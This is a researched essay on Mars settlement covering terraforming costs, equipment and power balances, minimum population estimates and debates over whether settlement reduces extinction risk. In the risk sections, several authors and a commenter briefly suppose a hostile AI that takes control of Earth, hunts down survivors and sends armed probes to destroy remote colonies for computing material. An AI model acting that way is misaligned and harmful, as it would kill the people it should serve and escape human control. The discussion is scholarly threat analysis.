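Kite, Essunfeld and colleagues (2026), in *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars*, estimate that if each metal particle stayed in the air for a year, factories on Mars would have to release 2 litres of metal a second to warm the planet by about 4 °C, and 60 litres a second to warm it by more than 35 °C. According to *Atmospheric dynamics of IR-active particles released from Mars' surface* (2025), researchers agree that seasonal meltwater would require more than 30 °C of warming. If the metal were aluminium, 60 litres a second would come to about 5 million tonnes a year, roughly 7% of world production. Mars has no factories, so this would be a large undertaking, but it would require much less industry than creating a new atmosphere.

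The greatest uncertainty is how long the particles would stay up. They could clump together, stick to natural dust or settle on the ground. Kite and colleagues say that the particles need to stay up for at least four months on average, and nobody has measured how long they would last under Martian conditions. The dust from Mars's global storms clears in about three months. If the particles lasted four months instead of a year, the required output would triple to about 180 litres a second.

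People would also have to keep supplying particles, because Mars has no ocean to store heat and its temperature responds within a year to a change in incoming or outgoing energy. Kite and colleagues assume that the warming would fade without fresh particles. Some researchers have wondered whether a single large dose could free enough water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, to keep Mars warm. *3D Global Climate Simulations of Synthetic Mars Warming* (2026) examines that possibility with a model in which nobody replaces the particles that fall, and bright ice in the Hellas basin works against the warming. Unless a feedback such as water vapour is strong enough to sustain the warming, a warmed Mars would have the same weakness as the tunnels at Kelud. If a war or an industrial collapse shut the factories, the meltwater would freeze again, probably within a few years.

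Kite and colleagues estimate that warming Mars by 35 °C would cost $14 billion to $46 billion a year, or $0.4 billion to $1.3 billion a year per degree, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten. They assume that delivering cargo to Mars will cost $2,000 per kilogram, while the advertised price today is about $100,000.

Even then, the air on Mars would be thin and unbreathable, and the soil toxic. The main gain would be liquid water in summer, which might support microbes and perhaps eventually plants. Kite and colleagues don't assume that anyone should do this. They want every step to be reversible, and they report general agreement that scientists should first search for existing Martian life.

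A settlement could benefit much sooner from warming a small area. A 3 cm layer of aerogel, a very light and transparent insulator, can raise the temperature beneath it by more than 60 °C. Covering one square kilometre would take about 3,000 tonnes of aerogel, which would cost $6 billion to ship even at the future price. About 750 square kilometres of mirrors in orbit could double the sunlight at a base for $2 billion to $3.5 billion. Turyshev also considers enclosed or covered areas plausible with near-future industry.

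### Would the ability to remake Mars be enough to repair Earth?

Critics of space settlement often argue, much as Zach Weinersmith did, that machines able to make Mars liveable could also repair Earth.

There is a very strong argument that a civilisation able to terraform Mars could also repair slow damage to Earth's climate. Human activity has added about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon dioxide to Earth's air, less than a third of the gas needed to raise the pressure on Mars by one millibar. Letting people go outside on Mars without pressure suits would take another 56 millibars, which is about 200 times as much gas as people would have to remove to undo the whole carbon dioxide increase on Earth. A civilisation that could add that much gas to Mars would also have the energy to undo the increase on Earth. Kite and colleagues expect that learning to build a biosphere on Mars would help people manage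 Earth's.

The argument is weaker for sudden catastrophes. People could spend centuries warming Mars, but after a supereruption they would have months before stored food ran out. The particles designed for Mars could, in principle, trap heat on Earth during a volcanic winter, but they would not restore the sunlight that crops had lost. Testing them on Earth would also be much more dangerous than testing them on Mars, because a mistake could harm billions of people rather than few or none. Being able to control a planet's climate would not help people stop a pandemic or a war.

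Repair also depends on industry that survives the catastrophe. A country with no working ports or power stations could not use a technology that needed both, even if its engineers had once known how. Machinery on Mars might survive a disaster on Earth, which is an advantage of a second industrial world, but it would be of little use to people on Earth if nobody could deliver it.

The argument is therefore a good one against abandoning a warming Earth for an open-air Mars. It is much weaker against a small, enclosed settlement meant to outlast a sudden disaster, because the residents would not need to change the planet. They would have to make their own air, food and spare parts indoors.

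## Whether a settlement could survive without Earth

Settlers could make much of what they need from Martian rock, ice and air. Continuing to do so for decades is harder, as machines wear out, medicines expire and people grow old. Turyshev's *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, published in October 2026, calculates what this would take. He sees credible engineering routes to a settlement that Earth supports, but thinks nobody can yet give a date for one that could outlive Earth's population.

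### Two balances

The first balance covers materials such as water, oxygen and food. The stock of each must never fall below a safe minimum, even if production matches consumption over the year. Suppose 1,000 people live in 100,000 cubic metres of sealed air and the machines that clean it stop. Oxygen would take nearly five days to fall by a seventh, but carbon dioxide would rise tenfold in about 16 hours.

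Repairs have to finish before any essential supply runs out, and supplies have to recover before the next breakdown. If a water plant is out of action for 10 days in every 35, it has 25 days to treat 35 days' wastewater, so it needs 1.4 times the capacity it would need if it never stopped. With any less, wastewater would build up until it overflowed even the largest tank.

The second balance covers equipment:

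yearly change in equipment = new equipment − wear rate × equipment in place

The wear rate is the share of equipment permanently lost each year despite repairs. A settlement with more equipment loses more each year, so it has to produce or import more to stay the same size.

### A settlement of 1,000 people

Turyshev applies these balances to a settlement of 1,000 residents with 30 tonnes of equipment each. The service lives in the table are design assumptions, since nobody has decades of experience running such machines on Mars.

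| Equipment | Tonnes per resident | Years in service | Tonnes to replace per resident each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop growing | 3 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Pressurised rooms and frames | 4 | 50 | 0.08 |
| Power supply | 3 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Cooling | 2 | 25 | 0.08 |
| Life support, chemistry and medicine | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Industry, vehicles and tools | 15 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Total | 30 | | 1.51 |

Growth of 1% a year adds another 0.3 tonnes, for a total of about 1.8 tonnes per resident per year. Half of the replacement mass goes to the industrial equipment itself.

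The full stock is 30,000 tonnes, and about 5% of it wears out each year. If the settlement starts with 3,000 tonnes and adds 1,000 tonnes a year, it gains about 850 tonnes in the first year, because 150 wear out. Wear increases as the stock grows, so growth slows and stops at about 19,900 tonnes, when 1,000 tonnes wear out each year. The settlement can never reach 30,000 tonnes at that rate, because a stock of that size loses 1,510 tonnes a year.

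Adding 3,000 tonnes of equipment a year is enough to reach the target stock in about 13 years, compared with nine if nothing wore out. Wear shrinks the yearly gain from 2,850 tonnes to about 1,490 as the stock approaches the target. The work would take 11 years with the longest service lives that Turyshev considers and 60 with the shortest, because near the end almost all the new equipment would only replace what had worn out.

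The settlement needs an average of 11.8 megawatts (MW) of electricity, not counting manufacturing. Lamps for five hectares of crops use 6.7 MW, and less than 2% of that becomes food energy. Another 2.1 MW runs dehumidifiers, because the crops release about 225 tonnes of water vapour a day. Air and water treatment, homes, clinics and food processing use the rest.

Making all the new equipment locally adds 7.75 MW. Turyshev assumes that processing takes 30 kilowatt-hours per kilogram and that a fifth of the output fails inspection, so each usable kilogram takes 37.5:

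1,810,000 kg × 37.5 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 7,750 kW

That brings the total to 19.5 MW. Other plausible service lives and manufacturing methods give anything from 13.5 to 59 MW.

Nobody has built anything close to a self-sufficient settlement on another world. NASA wants a lunar reactor that produces at least 100 kilowatts, and such a settlement would need the output of about 195 of them. NASA's MOXIE experiment, the only machine that has made oxygen on Mars, produced at most 12 grams an hour. A thousand people breathe about 35 kilograms an hour, though a settlement would recycle most of its oxygen.

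### Medicines, sensors and electronics

Most of a settlement's mass is simple to produce. Machines can pile up soil as a radiation shield without advanced manufacturing, and local factories might eventually make glass and metal beams. Computer chips, precise sensors, seals, catalysts and medicines weigh little but depend on long chains of specialised suppliers. A factory that makes 99% of its own mass locally can therefore still stop if Earth no longer supplies the remaining 1%.

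For the 1,000 residents, 1% of the yearly equipment is 18 tonnes, less than one 20-tonne lander could bring. Importing it would be so much cheaper than making it that settlers would have little reason to learn how. Turyshev gives a similar example of a factory that makes 100 tonnes a year of one family of products. Over ten years, including three to reach full output, the factory would reduce deliveries from Earth to 419 tonnes, down from 1,000. Even at full output, it would need 16 tonnes of imported materials and parts a year.

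Stockpiling could help with items that keep. At that 18 tonnes a year, a fifty-year supply would fit in nine 100-tonne cargo ships. But many medical supplies expire much sooner. The space station's portable blood analyser needs regular software updates and uses refrigerated cartridges that last six months. Of the 91 drugs with shelf-life records on the station's 2023 medicine list, 54 had a labelled life of three years or less. Drugs do not suddenly stop working on their expiry date, and in a small 2025 experiment by Plante and colleagues, simulated space radiation did not speed the decay of four kinds of pill.

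Expiring supplies are a greater problem on Mars because launch windows are 26 months apart, and missing one leaves 52 months between arrivals. A fresh batch of blood-test cartridges would cover only the first six months. Settlers would have to make new cartridges, store a longer-lasting kind or use another test.

### Radiation and gravity

Radiation is a serious danger on Mars, but settlers can largely protect themselves by digging shelters. A 180-day journey behind ordinary spacecraft walls would expose them to about 330 millisieverts (mSv), a unit that measures radiation's effect on the body. An unprotected person on the surface would receive about 232 mSv a year. NASA limits astronauts to 600 mSv over a career, though it calculates the dose differently.

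Turyshev sets a design target of 10 mSv a year from cosmic rays. Meeting it takes about 6.3 tonnes of soil or rock above each square metre, which is just over 2 metres of solid rock or about 4 metres of loose soil. A thin layer is worse than none, because cosmic rays hitting the rock produce showers of other particles. Ten centimetres of rock would raise the dose to 295 mSv a year.

With 3 metres of solid rock overhead, residents could spend about 45 minutes a day outdoors and stay within the radiation target. People with full-time outdoor jobs would exceed it about sevenfold, so robots would have to do most of that work. Covering 25 square metres of living and working space for each of 1,000 people would require 157,000 tonnes of material. At 100 tonnes a day, that would take a little over four years.

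Living underground would not protect settlers from low gravity. Turyshev cites an experiment in which Tsuji and colleagues (2026) kept mice in orbit at several levels of artificial gravity. At 67% of Earth's gravity, the mice kept normal muscle function and muscle-fibre types. At 33%, they were only partly protected. Martian gravity is 38% of Earth's, much closer to the lower level. In other experiments, mice that spent about 25 days at lunar gravity had roughly 30% less spongy bone in part of the thigh bone than mice on the ground.

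Settlers might have to live in rotating buildings to experience Earth's gravity. In open space, a habitat that turns twice a minute needs a radius of 224 metres to produce it. On the Martian surface, the radius would be about 207 metres, with floors tilted by 68 degrees. Ordinary materials could withstand the forces, but nobody has lived in such a building or raised a child in one. In one of the longer tests of fast rotation, four naval aviators spent 12 days in a room turning ten times a minute.

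### Pregnancy and childhood

Nobody has been pregnant, given birth or grown up in space. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX’s Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* says that colonising Mars depends on the untested assumption that people can reproduce and thrive on another planet.

Researchers have tested parts of reproduction in space with mice and rats. Freeze-dried mouse sperm kept on the space station for almost six years produced healthy pups on Earth. Two-cell mouse embryos grew on the station for four days and reached the stage just before they would implant in the womb. Rats have spent part of a pregnancy in orbit and given birth after landing. But no mammal has gone from conception to adulthood in space and then had young of its own.

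The newest results are mixed. Hong and colleagues (2026) studied female mice after 42 days in space. The mice became pregnant when they mated five days after landing, but their daughters had fewer litters and pups over nine months, and their granddaughters had fewer eggs in reserve. Turyshev cautions that the experiment cannot separate the effects of weightlessness, radiation and the stress of launch and landing. The mice were also weightless, so the result may not apply to Mars.

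Better animal experiments are possible within 10 to 20 years. Turyshev sketches one with six levels of gravity and both sexes, which would need at least 828 independent animals to show that a chosen measure of health stays close to normal. Even a good result would leave open whether the same is true of humans, and parents cannot consent to the risk on behalf of the first child.

Evidence on whether people who grow up in Martian gravity can have healthy children will be slow to gather because human generations are long. According to Wismayer, Musk expected in 2024 that people would land on Mars within ten years and that a city would exist there "for sure in 30", which means by 2054. If the first settlers arrived in 2034 and had children two years later, those children would turn 25 in 2061, seven years after Musk's date for the city. No one would know until around then whether they could have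 healthy children themselves.

### How many people a settlement needs

Published estimates of the smallest workable population range from 22 people to a million. They differ so much mainly because the researchers asked different questions.

The lowest estimate of the starting population a settlement needs comes from a computer simulation of individual settlers. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) treats a colony as stable if it has at least 10 people throughout 28 years, or recovers to that number quickly, because 10 people are enough to cover the paper's list of essential tasks. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* reports that a starting group of 22 met that test. This estimate is for an outpost and covers barely one generation.

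Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, asked how many people would have enough working hours to make everything they need. He was thinking of settlers whose supplies had stopped, for instance because a war on Earth had destroyed launch sites or a new government had cancelled the programme. His condition is

work needed per person < working time available per person

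Each settler has less work in a larger group because tasks can be shared. If a task would take one person living alone r hours, it takes each member of a group of n people r ÷ nᵃ hours, where a is higher for tasks that are easier to share. In a group of 100, each person does a twenty-fifth of a lone settler's work to run an oxygen plant, for which a is 0.7. Each does a quarter of a lone settler's work to farm, for which a is only 0.3 because every extra person adds to the food needed. Salotti estimated the hours for about 30 kinds of work and found that the condition holds above 110 people.

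Salotti calls his result a rough estimate, and his calculation contains a slip. He counts as working time three-quarters of the 41.7% of the day that people spend sleeping, eating and washing, when he evidently means three-quarters of the other 58.3%. With his published hours, the minimum population is about 250 using the working time he states and about 93 using the corrected figure.

Salotti's assumptions matter more than the slip. He assumes that settlers can make solar cells, spacesuits and simple vehicles without computers or robots, and that 110 people have all the necessary skills. Turyshev estimates that keeping one job staffed day and night takes about five people. If three-quarters of Salotti's 110 settlers can work, they could fill about 17 such jobs, with nobody left for other work.

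Geneticists ask how many founders a population needs to avoid the harm of inbreeding. In a simple model, the average level of inbreeding after G generations is

F = 1 − (1 − 1 ÷ 2N)ᴳ

where N is the *effective population*, roughly the number of people who pass on their genes in equal shares. After 40 generations, or about a thousand years, F is 33% with an N of 50 and 4.9% with an N of 400. For comparison, the child of two first cousins has an F of about 6%.

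*Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) simulates a starship crew and finds that 98 people could be enough. The crew would have to choose partners to limit inbreeding, and couples would not stay together for life. In an earlier simulation with fixed couples and a narrow age range for having children, the crew needed 150 to 180 people.

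In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended 40,000 people for a starship voyage of about 150 years, within a range of 14,000 to 44,000. Of the 40,000, 23,400 would be of reproductive age. He wanted the travellers to stay healthy even if a disaster killed many of them. In *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?* he contrasts this with a group that would "just squeak by". Frozen sperm and eggs could add genetic variety without more passengers, so genetics alone probably does not require tens of thousands of people on Mars.

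Musk's million is an estimate of how many people a city would need to run its own industrial economy. By Turyshev's figures, a million residents would need 30 million tonnes of equipment and would wear out 1.5 million tonnes of it a year. Musk's 10,000 flights would carry the people, but replacing their equipment from Earth would take almost 33,000 landings of 100 tonnes each at every launch window. A city that large would therefore have to make nearly everything itself. Better robots would reduce the number of people needed, but nobody knows by how much.

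The table sets out what each estimate is for and what it takes for granted.

| Estimate | People | Question | Takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Exploration of Mars Colonization* | 22 | Will at least 10 people remain for 28 years? | Working equipment and supplies from Earth |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | Can a crew avoid harmful inbreeding? | Strict rules about having children |
| Salotti | 110 | Are there enough working hours? | Simple industry and all the necessary skills |
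| Smith | 14,000 to 44,000 | Will a population stay healthy despite a disaster? | A ship or habitat that can support them |
| Musk | 1,000,000 | Can a city sustain itself? | Healthy reproduction in Martian gravity |

A settlement that has to outlive Earth would probably need more people for industry than for reproduction. A few hundred people might be enough to continue the species biologically, but they would still need somebody to make their medicines and electronics.

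### Sealed habitats and Antarctic stations

Biosphere 2 in Arizona is the best-known test of a sealed habitat. Its managers had to pump in oxygen after the level fell from 21% of the air to about 14% in 16 months. Microbes in the rich soil were using oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. Nobody knew this at first because the bare concrete walls absorbed much of the carbon dioxide the microbes produced, so it didn't rise to match the fall in oxygen. The designers had missed a loss in the first of Turyshev's balances.

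A later Chinese experiment, Lunar Palace 365 in Beijing, did better. Two crews of four took turns living in a smaller sealed habitat for 370 days. Turyshev reports that it recovered all the oxygen and water that people used, and 98.2% of its materials overall. This is strong evidence that a well-designed habitat can recycle air and water for a year. But both this habitat and the earlier one had outside electricity and Earth's gravity, and their crews didn't have to make their own pumps or lamps.

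Antarctic stations test isolation and supply over a much longer period. The Planetary Society's *A million people in 40 to 100 years* (2016) notes that NASA envisaged an Antarctic-style research station on Mars, with rotating crews, while Musk wanted a city. People have occupied the American station at the South Pole since the 1950s, and planes rarely reach it for about eight months each winter, but it still depends on deliveries.

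In 1999 Jerri Nielsen, the doctor at the Amundsen-Scott South Pole Station, found a lump in her breast during the winter. An aircraft dropped medicines and equipment in July, she treated herself with chemotherapy, and another plane flew her out in October. On Mars, the first delivery might have taken more than two years.

Supplying power has also been difficult. The US Navy ran a small nuclear reactor at McMurdo Station, on the Antarctic coast, from 1962 to 1972. It broke down often and produced less than 2 MW, about a tenth of what Turyshev's settlement would need. After it closed, crews shipped thousands of tonnes of contaminated rock to the United States.

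Antarctic stations show that many successive crews can live in a remote place without becoming more independent, as long as deliveries keep coming. Families have lived at Argentine and Chilean bases, where at least 11 children have been born. The stations are weaker evidence that self-sufficiency is impossible. No government has seriously tried to achieve it there, because supplying the stations by ship and aircraft is cheaper and an international agreement bans mining.

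Successful trials would also provide little evidence of safety over a century. To show with 95% confidence that a habitat has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophic failure for 100 years, engineers relying on operating experience alone would need about 30,000 years of operation without such a failure. Those years could be split among any number of identical habitats. Turyshev suggests testing the parts and barriers separately and calculating how they could fail together, as nuclear engineers do.

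### The case for partial independence

Advocates of settlement can reply that full self-sufficiency is too strict a test. If a disaster kills everyone on Earth but leaves the planet habitable, the settlers have to survive only until it is safe to return. They would not need to manufacture computer chips or know whether children can grow up on Mars, which are the two hardest requirements.

The supplies needed to wait several years look manageable. If 1,000 settlers grow half their food, a three-year reserve of the rest would weigh about 340 tonnes, or four cargo flights. Three years is long enough to wait for a launch window and fly home. The space station has recovered 98% of the water it collects. At that rate, a 200-tonne reserve would cover losses of drinking and washing water for almost seven years.

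On Turyshev's assumptions, a settlement that received no replacements would lose about 40% of its life-support equipment in five years, so it would need ample spare capacity at the start. For a group of 20 identical machines that each last 30 years on average, eight spares give a better than 99% chance of covering every failure for five years.

The settlers would also need ships and fuel to return to Earth. They could make methane and oxygen from Martian water and carbon dioxide, which would take at least 2.84 kilowatt-hours of energy per kilogram of propellant. If a ship needs 1,000 tonnes, making that much would take all of the settlement's electricity for about ten days at this minimum, and a real plant would use considerably more. Five ships could carry 500 people, the number Turchin and Green suggest for a lasting population. Returning from the Moon would be much quicker and easier.

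Adults could probably recover from the journey. Astronauts who have spent six months on the space station regain most of their mobility within about a month, though some have weaker bones a year later. *Technologized Reproduction in Space* raises the possibility that genetic adaptations to life off Earth could prevent people from returning, but such changes would take many generations, so they would not stop the first settlers. Children who grew up in low gravity might have more trouble than adults.

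The argument works best for a pandemic that kills everyone on Earth and then disappears for lack of hosts. It could also work after a large impact, if sunlight recovered within a few years. It fails if the danger outlasts the supplies. Fallout from cobalt-cased nuclear weapons, for example, loses only half its radioactivity every five years, so a settlement with five years of supplies would run out long before the worst-hit areas were safe.

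Partial independence is therefore a much more realistic goal for this century than a city that needs nothing from Earth. But it makes the settlement more like Jebari's underground shelter, which would not need rockets to bring its people home. The settlement would still offer distance from Earth, but that is worth paying for only if the disaster cannot reach the settlers in space.

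## Catastrophes that would reach a settlement too, and dangers that settlement might create

How well a settlement protects against a catastrophe depends on how that catastrophe spreads. Sulfur droplets from a volcano cannot cross space, but a radio message from Earth reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, and an infected passenger could arrive in about six months. Settling space might also create new dangers, such as war between worlds.

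### Which dangers stay on one world

Impacts and eruptions cause harm through blast, dust and lost sunlight, which would affect only one planet. Most natural pandemics would stay on Earth too, because the long voyage to a settlement would act as a quarantine. But people can carry HIV for years without symptoms, and someone designing a disease as a weapon could aim for a similar delay.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord argues that spreading to other planets protects humanity only from risks that strike each planet independently. In his view, disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are somewhat more likely to affect other planets if they affect one. He thinks hostile AI and vacuum collapse would probably affect every planet. Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path.

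Turyshev adds shared software and command systems to the list. A young settlement would probably run its air and water systems on software from Earth, so one malicious update could stop machines on both worlds. War can also kill settlers without reaching them, by stopping deliveries they still need.

A gamma-ray burst would hit Earth and Mars at almost the same time, but might do the settlers much less harm. On Earth, most of the damage would come from losing the ozone layer. Kenneth Roy (2020), a retired engineer, points out in a review of the book *Dark Skies* that heavily shielded settlements have no ozone layer to lose, and that their residents could later help repair Earth's. People who lived under 2 metres of rock and grew crops under lamps would have a good chance of surviving. This partly answers Ian Stoner's objection that a Mars colony could not escape a nearby supernova.

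| Danger | Could one event kill people on both Earth and Mars? |
|---|---|
| Impact or eruption | No, unless the settlement still needs deliveries |
| Natural pandemic | Unlikely, because of the long voyage |
| Nuclear war | Yes, if somebody attacks Mars or the deliveries stop |
| Engineered disease | Yes, if it spreads unnoticed or somebody carries it there |
| Hostile AI | Probably, by radio or by spacecraft |
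| Gamma-ray burst or nearby supernova | The radiation reaches both, but shielded settlers might survive |
| Vacuum collapse | Yes, if it is possible at all |

### Adding a common cause to the arithmetic

The earlier two-world calculation assumed that nothing could strike both worlds at once. To drop that assumption, let c be the chance per century of a common-cause catastrophe that kills everyone on every world. Let p be the chance that a world loses its people to a local disaster in a century without such a catastrophe. With one world, the chance of extinction is c + (1 − c)p. With two, it is

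c + (1 − c)p²

The table uses p = 1%.

| Number of worlds | Chance of extinction per century, no shared risk | With a shared risk of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1.495% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.510% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.5001% |

The second world still removes about two-thirds of the risk, but the third removes only another 0.01 percentage points, and no number of worlds can bring the total below 0.5%. Once there are two worlds, halving the shared risk reduces the total about 25 times as much as founding a third. Over ten thousand years, two worlds that resettle each other would face a 40% chance of extinction, compared with 1% without the shared risk.

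On Ord's estimates, the risks a settlement would share with Earth are much larger than those it would escape. A self-sufficient settlement would most clearly escape natural catastrophes, which he puts at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, and climate change, at 1 in 1,000. Removing both would lower his total existential risk from 16.7% to 16.6%. If a settlement could also escape half of the 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics, it would remove another 1.7 percentage points, more than 160 times the total natural risk. On these figures, the case for settlement depends far more on whether it can keep out a disease or an AI than on the protection it offers from asteroids and volcanoes.

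### Thorstad's model

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high level of human-made risk often makes protecting humanity less valuable, because a species in constant danger probably has a short future to protect.

His simplest model, adapted from Ord, assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v, that the risk of extinction is r in every century, and that nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

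V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people remove a fraction f of this century's risk but leave later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gains the value of this century, v, and the expected value of later ones, V, which together come to v/r. So the benefit is

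fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove but shortens the expected future in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

A settlement might last much longer than a century, so this result undervalues it. Thorstad also considers cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century for ever, which is worth

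f/(1 − f) × v/r

In the example above, a permanent second world cuts the risk from 1.495% to 0.510% a century, which adds about 129 centuries to humanity's expected survival. But if the total risk were 1 in 6 every century, permanently removing the 1 in 10,000 that comes from natural causes would add only about four months. Ord does not expect the risk to stay that high.

Protection is worth more if each century is more valuable than the last, for instance because the population grows, but it is still worth less when the risk is high. If value grows by the same amount each century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 50 centuries like this one if the risk is 0.2% per century, and half a century if it is 20%.

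### Would settlement end the time of perils?

People who believe both that humanity is in great danger and that reducing the danger has enormous value need a reason to expect the danger to fall. Thorstad calls this expectation the *time of perils hypothesis*, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. It holds that risk will stay high for a few centuries and then drop sharply if humanity survives. Settlement could cause this drop, since only an unlikely series of separate disasters could wipe out people on many worlds.

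The value of a 10% cut in this century's risk depends greatly on timing. The table shows that value if the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and 0.1% a century afterwards.

| Length of the dangerous period | Value of the cut |
|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 8.3 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

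The longer the dangerous period lasts, the less likely humanity is to survive into a safe one, whatever people do now. Settlement would therefore have to make humanity much safer within a few centuries. Thorstad accepts that it could greatly reduce natural risk, but by Ord's estimates most of the danger comes from engineered disease and AI. Thorstad doubts that a machine able to take control of all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists", and he thinks people who had killed everyone on Earth with a disease could probably get it to Mars.

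He concedes that, as Milan Ćirković argues in favor of settlement, people spread over many light-years might have years to prepare for a catastrophe coming from another star. But spreading that far would take many millennia, so it cannot make the dangerous period short.

Thorstad uses the example of a deliberate pandemic, which is the kind least favourable to settlers. If a laboratory released a disease by accident, nobody would be trying to take it to Mars, and the settlers could turn ships away as soon as they heard the news. His doubts about AI are harder to answer, because an AI trying to kill everyone could keep looking for survivors.

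Matthew Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that many settlements might fall but some would probably escape. A hostile AI or a dangerous ideology that travels by radio can reach a settlement only if someone there receives it. Some groups would settle other worlds to get away from Earth, for religious or moral reasons or to preserve humanity, and would cut off contact. Only a minority would have to succeed. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of isolating themselves, there would be an 89% chance that at least one did.

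A commenter on Rendall's post objects that an AI intent on killing everyone would not need a receiver, because it could send an armed probe, which is far easier than sending a colony. Rendall answers that an AI would need strange motives to attack a remote hermit settlement. The commenter replies that an AI seeking all available material for computing would have a reason to attack even a colony on Pluto.

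Isolation also has drawbacks that Rendall does not account for. A settlement that cuts off contact loses its imports, so it must already be self-sufficient. If it stays hidden permanently, it cannot resettle worlds that lose their people, and resettlement provided most of the long-run protection in the two-world calculation.

### Deudney's six threats

Settlement could also increase the shared risk. With p = 1% and c = 0.5%, a second world lowers the chance of extinction by just under 1 percentage point a century. If founding it raised the shared risk by more than that, humanity would be safer with one world. If the settlement protected people only from natural risk, which Ord puts at 1 in 10,000, an added danger of 1 in 10,000 would cancel the benefit.

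The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks the added danger is much greater than the benefit. He argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that the use of space as a route for long-range missiles has already made nuclear war more likely. He concludes, as quoted in Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, that "Space colonization is likely to result in human extinction and should be avoided."

He draws on the study of relations between states. Settlements would have no higher authority to resolve their disputes, and their weapons would be very powerful compared with the small places where people lived. He compares this situation to the scattered islands of Polynesia "with hydrogen bombs". He expects attack to be much easier than defence, which would give each side a reason to strike first.

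The table lists the six threats he identifies, with replies from The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, an article in favour of settlement.

| Deudney's term | What might happen | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Malefic geopolitics | Worlds grow apart and go to war | Plentiful energy and materials leave less to fight over |
| Natural threat amplification | Somebody steers an asteroid at Earth | Nuclear weapons are easier to aim and hide |
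| Restraint reversal | Rivalry in space makes governments abandon arms treaties | Nobody can predict treaties centuries ahead |
| Hierarchy enablement | Fear of attack from space leads to a totalitarian world government | Past totalitarian states faced no greater threats than many democracies |
| Alien generation | Settlers become new species that care little for human beings | People may alter themselves on Earth first |
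| Monster multiplication | More groups invent more things, some of them disastrous in unforeseen ways | True, but such a disaster could also begin on Earth and kill everyone there |

According to The Space Review, Deudney rates only two of the six threats, new species and unforeseen inventions, as existential. He rates war and asteroid attack as catastrophic, and the other two as serious. His prediction of extinction therefore depends heavily on the two threats that are hardest to assess.

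The article's best criticism is that the book gives no numbers and never compares these threats with a future in which people stay on Earth. Many of the dangerous technologies do not depend on settlement. Roy expects people to develop genetic engineering, nanotechnology and advanced AI anyway because they are so useful. He suggests that isolated laboratories in space could make the research safer, since people could destroy a laboratory if something got out of control. That would help more with a microbe in a sealed building than with an AI that could communicate by radio.

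Roy agrees with Deudney that fast spacecraft would be dangerous, but exaggerates in calling a space shuttle travelling at a tenth of the speed of light "a planet killer". A 100-tonne craft at that speed would carry about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ joules, equal to roughly 11,000 megatons of TNT. That is probably more than the energy of all the world's nuclear weapons, but less than a thousandth of what the Chicxulub asteroid released.

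Deudney supports some activity in space. He wants more satellites and robotic probes to study Earth and the cosmos, and an asteroid defence system that no single country controls. He also wants governments to give up long-range missiles and ban settlements on Mars and asteroids. Law & Liberty doubts that a settlement ban would hold, because a powerful state might break it for prestige or military advantage, and other countries might not be willing to stop it.

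### Torres and Kovic

Émile Torres, a philosopher who drew on Deudney's work before the book appeared, takes the argument to other stars. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) sets out Torres's reasoning in steps:

1. People on different worlds would change through evolution and technology, and would develop different languages, religions and governments.
2. They would find each other harder to understand and trust.
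3. Each would arm itself for defence, and its neighbours would take the weapons for preparations to attack. Students of international relations call this the *security dilemma*, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.
4. No common government could keep order. A message to a star 20 light-years away takes 20 years, and a ship at a quarter of the speed of light takes 80.
5. Threats of retaliation would not keep the peace either, because with so many possible attackers the victim might not know whom to strike back at.

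Torres concludes that spreading through space could raise the chance of extinction, and favours delaying it as long as possible.

In *Risks of space colonization* (2021), Marko Kovic takes a position between Torres and the advocates. He calls settlement humanity's best bet for long-term survival, but warns that three groups of risks, which he calls prioritisation, aberration and conflict risks, could outweigh its benefits. He wants people to work out how to govern settlements before they build them, but notes that governments have made almost no progress on space governance in recent decades.

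### Ćirković's reply

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković objects that Torres treats a colony on Mars and an empire of galaxies as the same kind of thing. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours. Even the years or decades needed to reach nearby stars are comparable to the delays ancient empires lived with, especially if people come to live much longer. Only delays of thousands of years or more, he argues, would have the effects Torres describes. Ćirković calls the idea that a Mars colony would lead to new species and deadly conflict "unsupported, counterintuitive, and, frankly, naïve".

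He also thinks war between stars would seldom make sense. Attackers would have to carry their forces across enormous distances, and defenders could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Anyone who wanted resources could find billions of undefended stars. He thinks no known physics would allow the galaxy-destroying weapons that Torres imagined. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns.

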